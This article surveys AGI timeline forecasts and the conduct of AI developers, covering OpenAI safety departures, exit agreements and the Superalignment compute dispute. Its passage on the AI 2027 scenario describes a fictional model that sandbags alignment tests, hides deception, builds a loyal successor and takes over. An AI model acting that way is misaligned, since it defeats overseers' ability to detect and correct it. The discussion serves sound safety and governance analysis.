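# AGI timelines and whether AI developers can act responsibly as AGI approaches

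## What AGI timelines are and what responsible conduct would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task, from drafting contracts to designing experiments. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist. People have made these forecasts for decades, with mixed results. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a small research group, reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Today some of the shortest timelines come from people who build AI or used to. Several of them resigned because they did not trust their employers to act responsibly once AGI came close.

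Three of those employers matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. METR is a nonprofit that measures what developers' models can do and builds no frontier models itself.

### Same word, different dates

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the public to the AGI era. Within days Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Two months later the AI Futures Project, whose timelines are among the shortest in the field, still placed AGI in the future. Its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

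Most of that gap comes from what people mean by "AGI". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, were forecasting AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that a system must figure out without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Astra also scored 97.6% on a very hard mathematics test but only 41.4% on a test that resembles ordinary office work. These results could support calling Astra AGI if the term means the ability to work out unfamiliar problems, but not if it means being able to replace the expert in every office. ARC Prize, which runs the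 puzzle test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Other definitions set different thresholds. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is much easier than matching the best specialist in every field. Google DeepMind has proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) develops this approach by comparing AI with people across a range of cognitive abilities. With levels, forecasters have to specify which one they mean when they predict when AGI will arrive.

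Even within one survey, the wording of a question can change the forecast date, which is a good reason not to rely on any single survey number. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years.

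### From coding to everything

Because "AGI" is hard to define, careful forecasters divide progress toward it into milestones. The AI Futures Project uses three and expects them in this order.

The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The difference between the two is research taste, the ability to choose a promising direction, pick the right experiment and learn from the result. A company with perfect coders but poor taste could run experiments efficiently but would choose bad ones. The last milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating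 AI, is AGI in the strict sense given above. Superintelligence goes further and is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The order matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research even better. If this works well, the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AGI could be short. Mowshowitz (2026) takes that view in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a long commentary on the November forecasts. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines usually reject this step. They expect progress outside AI research to depend on things that clever researchers can't just think up, such as data from other fields. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research therefore doesn't change their minds about AGI, and Tadepalli argues that it shouldn't.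 One can consistently expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and AGI much later.

Forecasters still disagree about dates even when they agree on the milestone. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, although they had built their forecasting model together.

### How to read a forecast

A serious AGI timeline assigns probabilities to a range of dates. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The median and the single most likely year can be years apart, though they are easily confused. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spread the remaining 50% over the decades after that. The most likely year would then be 2027, while the median would be the end of 2030.

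Real forecasts have this lopsided shape because a milestone can arrive only so soon but could be delayed almost indefinitely. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The median is five years after the 10% date and more than fifty years before the 90% date.

Much of the press confused the most likely year with the median when covering *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The report told a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive, and set it in 2027 because that was the group's most likely year, though their medians were later. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. When the group published new numbers, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median and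 reported that the forecast had moved much later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the medians had moved later, but by less than that comparison implied.

Forecast dates can also depend on conditions that are easy to miss. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts about a demanding version of AGI, a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a headline date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of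 AGI by 2050 under the assumption gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050, and even odds some time in the late 2050s. This calculation is only roughly legitimate, since each figure is the middle of many people's answers. The forecast range is also wide, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065, on the same assumption.

The forecasting assumption that matters most for judging companies is that nobody deliberately slows down. Until the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project was vague about this. Its supplementary material implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. In August it clarified that its forecasts now describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast makes the same assumption, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

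Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of being reached by the end of 2027 if development continues at full speed, and also sees a one-in-three chance that companies or governments will hold development back enough to prevent that. The overall chance of reaching it by then is 40%. If companies stopped development in the spring of 2027 and the milestone wasn't reached, the 60% would not have been wrong, because it was conditional on full speed, but readers who treated it as an unconditional prediction would count it as a miss.

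### Why the date and the conduct are one subject

Short timelines leave less time for the research and regulation that are supposed to make AGI safe. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, is unfinished. Legislatures take years to pass a law and more years to enforce it. If AGI arrives around 2050, a careless company can be caught, sued or regulated first, and researchers have a couple of decades to learn from what went wrong. If the Superhuman AI Researcher comes in 2027, companies will have to rely mostly on whatever safeguards they have in place that year. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system, so they call a pause or a substantial slowdown incredibly urgent. Mowshowitz is less sure of the date, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but says he has seen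 no plan that would make superintelligence in that year likely to go well.

Short timelines also increase the reward for being first. A company that builds an AI better at AI research than any human can use it to develop the next model, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of fading. Developers would then have the most reason not to slow down just when caution matters most, a problem that theorists have modelled as a race. Ordinary commercial pressure also discourages caution. In 2024, according to TIME, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter arguing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

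Developers can also change when AGI arrives by holding back a model or moving computing power from building AI to checking it. The size of the effect depends on their rivals. A leader that stops alone delays AGI by about as long as the next developer needs to catch up. In August the AI Futures Project put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months, and the gap between the leading American companies may well be smaller. A joint slowdown, which people in the field call pacing the frontier, could delay AGI much longer but would require far more trust.

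Forecasters also depend on companies for their evidence. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the forecasters in the AI Futures group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and the biggest reason was a METR report based on a look inside Anthropic. If Anthropic had kept METR out, the public forecast would probably still be the August one.

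### Five tests of responsible conduct

Outsiders can check five kinds of behaviour by a company, though they cannot inspect its motives.

One test of responsible conduct is whether a company keeps its promises when doing so would hurt it. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the company has no reason to pause. The real test comes when the promise requires a pause while a rival is ahead or a share sale is near. Breaking a promise can be justified if the company made it in ignorance and has since learned better. It then matters whether the company announced the change and gave its reasons, and whether it discovered the flaw only when keeping the promise would have hurt.

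A company should also give safety work the resources it promised. In AI that mostly means computing power, which safety researchers need for experiments and product teams also want. Outsiders find this hard to check because companies seldom publish how they divide their computing power, so the evidence tends to come from people who worked there.

Responsible conduct also includes telling outsiders the truth about accidents, dangerous abilities and timelines. A company can gain by skewing its timeline in either direction, because a short timeline attracts investors and a long one keeps regulators calm. The Huxiu essay treats the September announcements of AGI as a tool for moving capital and markets. That may be right, but it would be a mistake to dismiss everything company leaders say about dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored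 18 months of predictions and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress, while company leaders had overestimated it only slightly.

The fourth test is whether a company slows or stops when it meets its own warning thresholds. The large developers publish safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards and what the company will do if the safeguards are not ready. Critics can hold a company to a threshold even if they disagree with it, because the company wrote it. However, the company usually decides for itself whether it has met a threshold, and if the threshold is vague enough, it can always decide that it has not.

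The last test is whether staff may speak openly about problems. Employees see problems first, and much of what the public knows about the other four tests has come from them. A company can fairly ask them to protect trade secrets, but not to promise never to criticise it. By TIME's account, Kokotajlo gave up about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign such a promise when he left OpenAI. The 2024 letter called for a "right to warn": protection from reprisal, anonymity for those who raise concerns, and a culture of open criticism inside the companies.

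Reasonable people weigh these tests differently, partly because their timelines differ. Someone who expects AGI next year may give stopping at the threshold more weight than the other four tests combined. Honesty and open criticism probably matter more to someone who expects AGI in the 2050s, because they let a society correct its mistakes over decades.

Some people reject the idea that slowing down is the responsible choice. Anthropic has long defended its existence by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. A company that drops out loses its influence over industry practice and governments, and it can no longer study the most capable models from the inside. Lifland and colleagues, who want a pause, accept part of the worry about rivals because they expect that China could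 probably steal the recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

The argument depends on two conditions. Rivals must be close behind, so that stopping would gain little time. The careful company must also behave differently from them when it matters, or its position at the front benefits nobody. The five tests address the second condition, and they apply to every developer, since any of them can say that its rivals are worse.

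## OpenAI, 2022 to 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo and the safety staff who left

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, studying how companies and governments should handle advanced AI and forecasting when it would arrive. He came to think AGI would probably exist by about 2027. He had hoped OpenAI would grow more careful as that date approached, but he resigned in April 2024. On his LessWrong profile, he says he quit after losing confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI".

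Over the next seven months, both heads of OpenAI's long-term safety team left, as did the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness and a researcher who had worked on safety there for four years. They had different reasons, and some people who left in that period never mentioned safety.

### What he saw at OpenAI

In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed Kokotajlo for Fortune about the plan he and others in the industry had in 2022. Companies would study the long-term risks of AGI and promise in advance what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use the results as a template for law. The plan depended on companies accepting binding rules based on their voluntary ones.

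Kokotajlo later told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that in 2023 he urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot to safety" and put more effort into guarding against risks and less into improving models. He said Altman agreed but little changed. That November the board of OpenAI's parent nonprofit fired Altman, most of the staff rebelled, and Altman returned within days. Three board members who cared about AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo told Goldman that this "sealed the deal" for him, though he did not know what had happened behind the scenes. He also described a chilling effect on colleagues who tried to publish research on risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what could be published.

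An older grievance was that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a safety review that the two companies required. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which reports that Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Farrow and Marantz that people at the company had ignored the breach.

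None of this came close to a catastrophe. Kokotajlo was inferring how the company would behave under enormous pressure from how it behaved under moderate pressure, and that kind of inference can fail. A company might allow a chatbot test without much scrutiny and still halt something it believed could kill people. His answer, as far as the interviews give one, is that people's sense of what is reasonable shifts with their incentives. He told Goldman that it was "not surprising" for companies to conclude that humanity would benefit if they won the race, because their incentives favoured that conclusion.

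### The argument, step by step

Kokotajlo explains his reasoning most fully in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), an essay he drafted around the time he resigned and published a year later. The essay is about AGI developers in general and uses OpenAI mainly as an example.

He starts from the date. He thinks there is a good chance that some company will train AGI, in the strict sense, before 2030.

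He then argues that the public won't know when a company first builds AGI. He guesses that companies usually announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after they first have it. Near AGI he expects them to wait longer, because their leaders will fear that the public will turn against them, rivals will speed up to catch them, and the government will shut the project down. Meanwhile the company would be using the system to automate its own research, so it might have built several better systems by the time anyone outside heard about the first AGI.

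If so, only a few dozen people would be checking whether the most powerful AI in the world could be trusted. Kokotajlo gives OpenAI's Preparedness and Superalignment teams as examples. An equally small group of executives, with some White House officials, would read their reports and decide which concerns to act on. In one case he imagines, the safety staff propose redesigning and retraining the model so that people can monitor its thinking. This would take a lot of time and money and produce a less powerful model, nobody is sure the method works, and the current model seems to be behaving well, so an executive could reject the proposal without feeling reckless.

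Kokotajlo divides alignment failures into those that a developer can notice and fix and those in which the system tries to stop the developer from noticing. Engineers cope well with failures they can see. SpaceX, for example, can lose a rocket, find the fault and launch another. But he thinks one hidden failure could be catastrophic if the AI is more capable than the people overseeing it and has wide access to the company's systems. He expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few hidden failures. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the small group in charge believes is aligned.

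He adds that success would also be dangerous, because the same few people would control something that could help them take over a government. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to hold on to power, for instance to avoid trial for risks they took earlier.

He therefore wants AI companies' chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. He thinks companies should publish what their best internal systems can do once their models reach set scores on agreed benchmarks. They should also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the companies' internal models, and publish a safety case, a written argument for why the system is not endangering the public. Employees should be free to criticise that safety case online without asking permission first.

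Kokotajlo used to think openness would make things worse by provoking a race. He changed his mind because he now believes rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China would learn of an American AGI project anyway. He points out that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

One reader objected in a comment on the essay that openness would do little about the concentration of power. The reader argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent system holds the power, and that humanity has no reliable way to combine everyone's wishes into a set of goals. Kokotajlo says he is less sure of his policy proposals than of the diagnosis, and he accepts that publishing more would give some bad actors information they want.

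People who think a company could manage AGI responsibly mostly disagree with Kokotajlo about how often dangerous flaws escape testing. If testing usually reveals them, a small, competent team may be enough, and secrecy is more a political problem than a safety one. If it doesn't, safety depends heavily on how many people are checking and how independent they are, so it is alarming when a company loses them.

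### The price of speaking freely

Other people who left OpenAI had signed the promise of silence that Kokotajlo refused, and their contracts kept them from saying so.

Kelsey Piper of Vox, whose reports Pixel Envy quotes in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, obtained the papers and explained the arrangement in May 2024. OpenAI paid staff partly in profit participation units, which work much like shares. New employees signed papers saying that anyone who left had sixty days to sign a "general release" or lose their units, including those they had already earned. In legal use, that phrase normally means a simple promise not to sue, and few people thought much about it. When they left, they found that the release also banned them from criticising OpenAI for life, even on the basis of public information, and from revealing that the ban existed. OpenAI also controlled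 the only sales at which former staff could sell their units. Gizmodo reported that some had a week to choose between signing and losing their equity.

Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that the equity, which TIME valued at about $2 million, would have made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He still had to keep the confidentiality he had agreed to when he joined OpenAI, so refusing let him give his opinion of the company but not reveal its secrets. Asked at the time whether it had been worth it, he said he didn't know.

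Altman replied the day after Piper's first report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so even if people refused to sign. He apologised for the clause, saying he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about it. Gizmodo reported that Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and a former head of personnel had signed documents containing the clawback provisions. Executives do sign papers they haven't read, so his account could be true, but it would mean he didn't know he had signed documents allowing the company to cancel its employees' vested equity. Within a week of Piper's report, OpenAI was releasing most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements.

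By Altman's account, Kokotajlo's refusal should have cost him nothing. But Kokotajlo couldn't have known that when he refused, and the threat could keep people quiet whether or not OpenAI meant to carry it out. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. In June he signed a public letter about the industry's dangers. The silence of others who left before the summer of 2024 is therefore very weak evidence of what they thought.

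### A right to warn, and the law since

Saunders and Kokotajlo were among the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. By Time's count, eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

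The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by touching anyone's vested pay.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

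The last of these is the most demanding for a company. The signatories limited it by accepting that, once a proper anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first.

OpenAI partly met the first principle by retreating on the exit agreements. A spokesperson quoted by Goldman responded to wider criticism by saying that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

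The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report illegal acts, when no law forbade most of the things they were worried about. California has since filled part of that gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The act bars developers of the largest models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, roughly an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do over a billion dollars of damage. Those employees may report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

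The protection is narrower than what the letter asked for. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a forecaster in Kokotajlo's old post might not qualify. It also does not cover talking to a newspaper. The European Union's general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. It protects current and former workers and sometimes allows them to go public, but it covers only reports of lawbreaking. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill for AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

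### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it said it had no solution for. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which Farrow and Marantz say could have been worth more than a billion dollars.

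Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got anything close to that share. It received much less in the regular quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that it had to give up its more ambitious ideas.

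Two years later, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it had received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Researchers suspected that the company was saving its better hardware for products that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

The 1–2% and 20% figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI delivered less than a tenth of what it promised. The promise was a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, spread over four years, and the company's total was growing fast. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to interpret the promise. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. If it meant 5% a year and, for illustration, OpenAI's computing power had doubled by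 the spring of 2024, the team would have been due about 2.5% of the new total. In that case, 1–2% would still be a shortfall, but a much smaller one. If nearly all of the computing power was due in the last year, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team.

The generous readings don't fit well with what the managers reportedly said. According to the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz quotes, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. A promise of a few per cent would have been realistic. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so it may have kept safety researchers from leaving OpenAI.

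The sources disagree about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five people told Kahn that it got worse after the fight over Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never came back to work, which left the team without anyone senior enough to argue for its share. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If that is right, the fight over Altman cannot have caused it, and the likelier cause is that everyone at an AI company wants the same chips.

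OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. He thought OpenAI should put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In the line that most newspapers quoted, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike did not say that AGI was close or that OpenAI should stop building it. By the end of the month he was doing similar work at Anthropic, so his complaint was evidently more with OpenAI than with frontier development itself.

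OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other groups. Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint statement that did not mention the 20%. They pointed to the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for catastrophic risks, and to the work that had gone into releasing GPT-4 safely. They also said they did not know when future systems would meet the company's safety bar for release, and that any resulting delays would be fine.

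There is a serious case for the general approach Altman and Brockman wanted, which was to test existing models closely and rely less on theories about models that did not yet exist. Many engineers would say that people have made other technologies safe this way. That could justify closing a team that worked on hypothetical superintelligence. But Altman and Brockman did not give it as a reason for withholding the computing power, and OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked.

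### How many left, and why

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. He saw no coordination in the departures and thought people were "individually giving up". He suspected that those who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for what would come with it, but he said he could not speak for all of them.

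That caution is needed because the count comes from one critic who had left the company four months earlier, and it depends on whom he classed as working on AGI safety. Goldman gives no turnover rate for OpenAI's other teams, so it is hard to tell how unusual the loss was. Some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work, and many other staff worked on the safety of current products. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee in May and appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board in August.

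Goldman's list includes John Schulman, another co-founder, but his public explanation for leaving contradicts the idea that he had given up on OpenAI. When he left for Anthropic that August, he wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and get back to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it.

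Sutskever's views when he left are less clear. According to the New Yorker, in the autumn of 2023 he compiled seventy pages of internal messages to show the board why Altman and Brockman should not run the company, and had concluded that Altman's conduct was not conducive to a safe AGI. He later said he deeply regretted his part in Altman's firing. In his farewell post, reported by Fortune (2024), he wrote that he was "confident" OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to leave politely. He did not give safety as his reason for leaving, but the farewell post alone is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about it.

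Some researchers thought the departures mattered less than the headlines implied. Goldman cites the prominent scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who held that AGI was decades away and that the safety community had exaggerated its dangers. On that view, a company that moves staff from speculative risks to present ones is using them sensibly. But the broken promise and the exit agreements would count against OpenAI no matter when AGI arrives.

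The same month, California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed it. Jason Kwon argued for the company that Washington should make such rules, since a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. In a passage The Decoder quotes, they said they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. OpenAI's preference for federal law may have been sincere, but the plan Kokotajlo had joined with was for voluntary commitments to lead to legislation, and he called the company's opposition "a betrayal of the plan". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

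### Brundage and Adler

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the company and the world were on course to be ready in time was a separate question.

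This is a milder charge than Kokotajlo's. Brundage accused nobody of bad faith, and he left largely because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. But his charge is more worrying in one respect, because it applies to every company. A careful researcher could respond to the problems Kokotajlo saw at OpenAI by moving to a better employer, as Leike did, but if Brundage was right, no employer was handling the problem adequately, and much of the missing work was up to governments. OpenAI broke up his team when he left and spread its members across other groups. Fortune (2024) also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its release that spring.

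Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years of safety work there, including on tests for dangerous capabilities. He explained why on X the following January, writing that no company had solved alignment and that the faster they all raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. Even if a company truly wants to develop AGI responsibly, he wrote, its rivals can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up.

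Suppose a company thinks its new model needs six months of testing, and a rival that is three months behind plans to do none. If the company does all the testing, the rival releases first, takes the customers and has more money for its next model. If the company stops after three months, it releases at the same time as the rival, with a model it considers only half tested. This can happen without anyone being greedy or dishonest. A more cautious chief executive would not help much, because they would face the same choice. Adler wanted companies to be candid about what regulation would stop this.

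His argument helps explain some of OpenAI's behaviour. A company in a race will be reluctant to give a fifth of its chips to research that doesn't improve its current products, and it can be expected to keep testing periods short. But his argument doesn't excuse everything, because no rival forced OpenAI to name the 20% figure or to tie its employees' pay to their silence.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

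## AI 2027: a forecast by former lab staff and how it was revised

In April 2025, a year after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how a leading company might build superintelligence and what its leaders would decide along the way. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, Center for AI Policy founder Thomas Larsen and Harvard student Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo had written one earlier scenario of this kind, in August 2021, which ran to 2026. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say it got many things wrong, but it predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

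The group wrote the new scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments, and took comments from more than a hundred readers. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, but that median had moved to 2028 by the time they published. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explained that they mostly kept the story's dates because moving them by a year or two would have been a lot of work.

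### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the field, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. In early 2026 its models make algorithmic progress 50% faster than its staff could manage alone, and by January 2027 they triple it. China steals the weights of the current model, Agent-2, in February. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever has them can run it.)

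In AI 2027, AI surpasses people at coding first. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes software better than any person. Kokotajlo and colleagues equate this workforce to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at thirty times normal speed. But algorithmic progress rises only to four times the human rate, because people still have to choose which experiments to run and the company has a limited number of chips.

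In September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and its 300,000 copies make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Superintelligence comes within months, roughly a year after AI took over coding.

OpenBrain behaves much as Kokotajlo's essay on secret AGI development predicted. It keeps Agent-2 and its successors in-house for months. At first only about 250 people, a fifth of them government officials, know what Agent-2 can do. The company had agreed to show its models to British government testers before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the testers see nothing. When the Pentagon requires security clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk. OpenBrain has an alignment team, but the company's leaders expect anyone who doubts the models to prove that something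 is wrong.

By September, the safety team has found that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks, which suggests that it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect themes of deception and takeover even when its work doesn't involve them. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The team asks the company to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and design a more transparent model, but DeepCent is only two months behind. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. In response, the White House sets up a committee of company leaders and officials to oversee OpenBrain, and the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

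### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and edits its written rules, and the warning signs disappear. The leaders conclude that the fixes worked, but Agent-4 has only become more careful. It designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the company, the government and finally the armed forces hand that successor more and more control. China, frightened by its own evidence of misalignment, offers large concessions for a pause, but the US president refuses because America is winning. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

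In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to share memories and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers question the copies separately, catch them contradicting one another, and persuade the company to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses emergency powers to take computing power from its American competitors, which raises the company's share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. The researchers have an aligned model by January 2028 and superintelligence in April, under the control of a small group of executives and officials.

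The two endings differ in how the leaders respond to ambiguous evidence while a rival is close. In the race ending, they want proof before they will give up a two-month lead, and they assume a problem is fixed when a symptom disappears. In the slowdown ending, they act on suspicion and accept a weaker product, but only after a leak, a public outcry and the government taking over part of their authority. That ending also depends on alignment being solvable in a few months. Lifland told AXRP that the group had tried to write a happy ending in which the slowdown could last longer if necessary, but had trouble making the geopolitics believable.

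A vote in a story is not evidence of how real executives would vote. The extinction is also less certain than the rest of the race ending, since Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone at below 50%. OpenBrain's position already looks dated. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of that year, and it tells a new story in which OpenBrain has two rivals one month behind, a position that leaves a company even less time for caution.

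### What the forecasting model does

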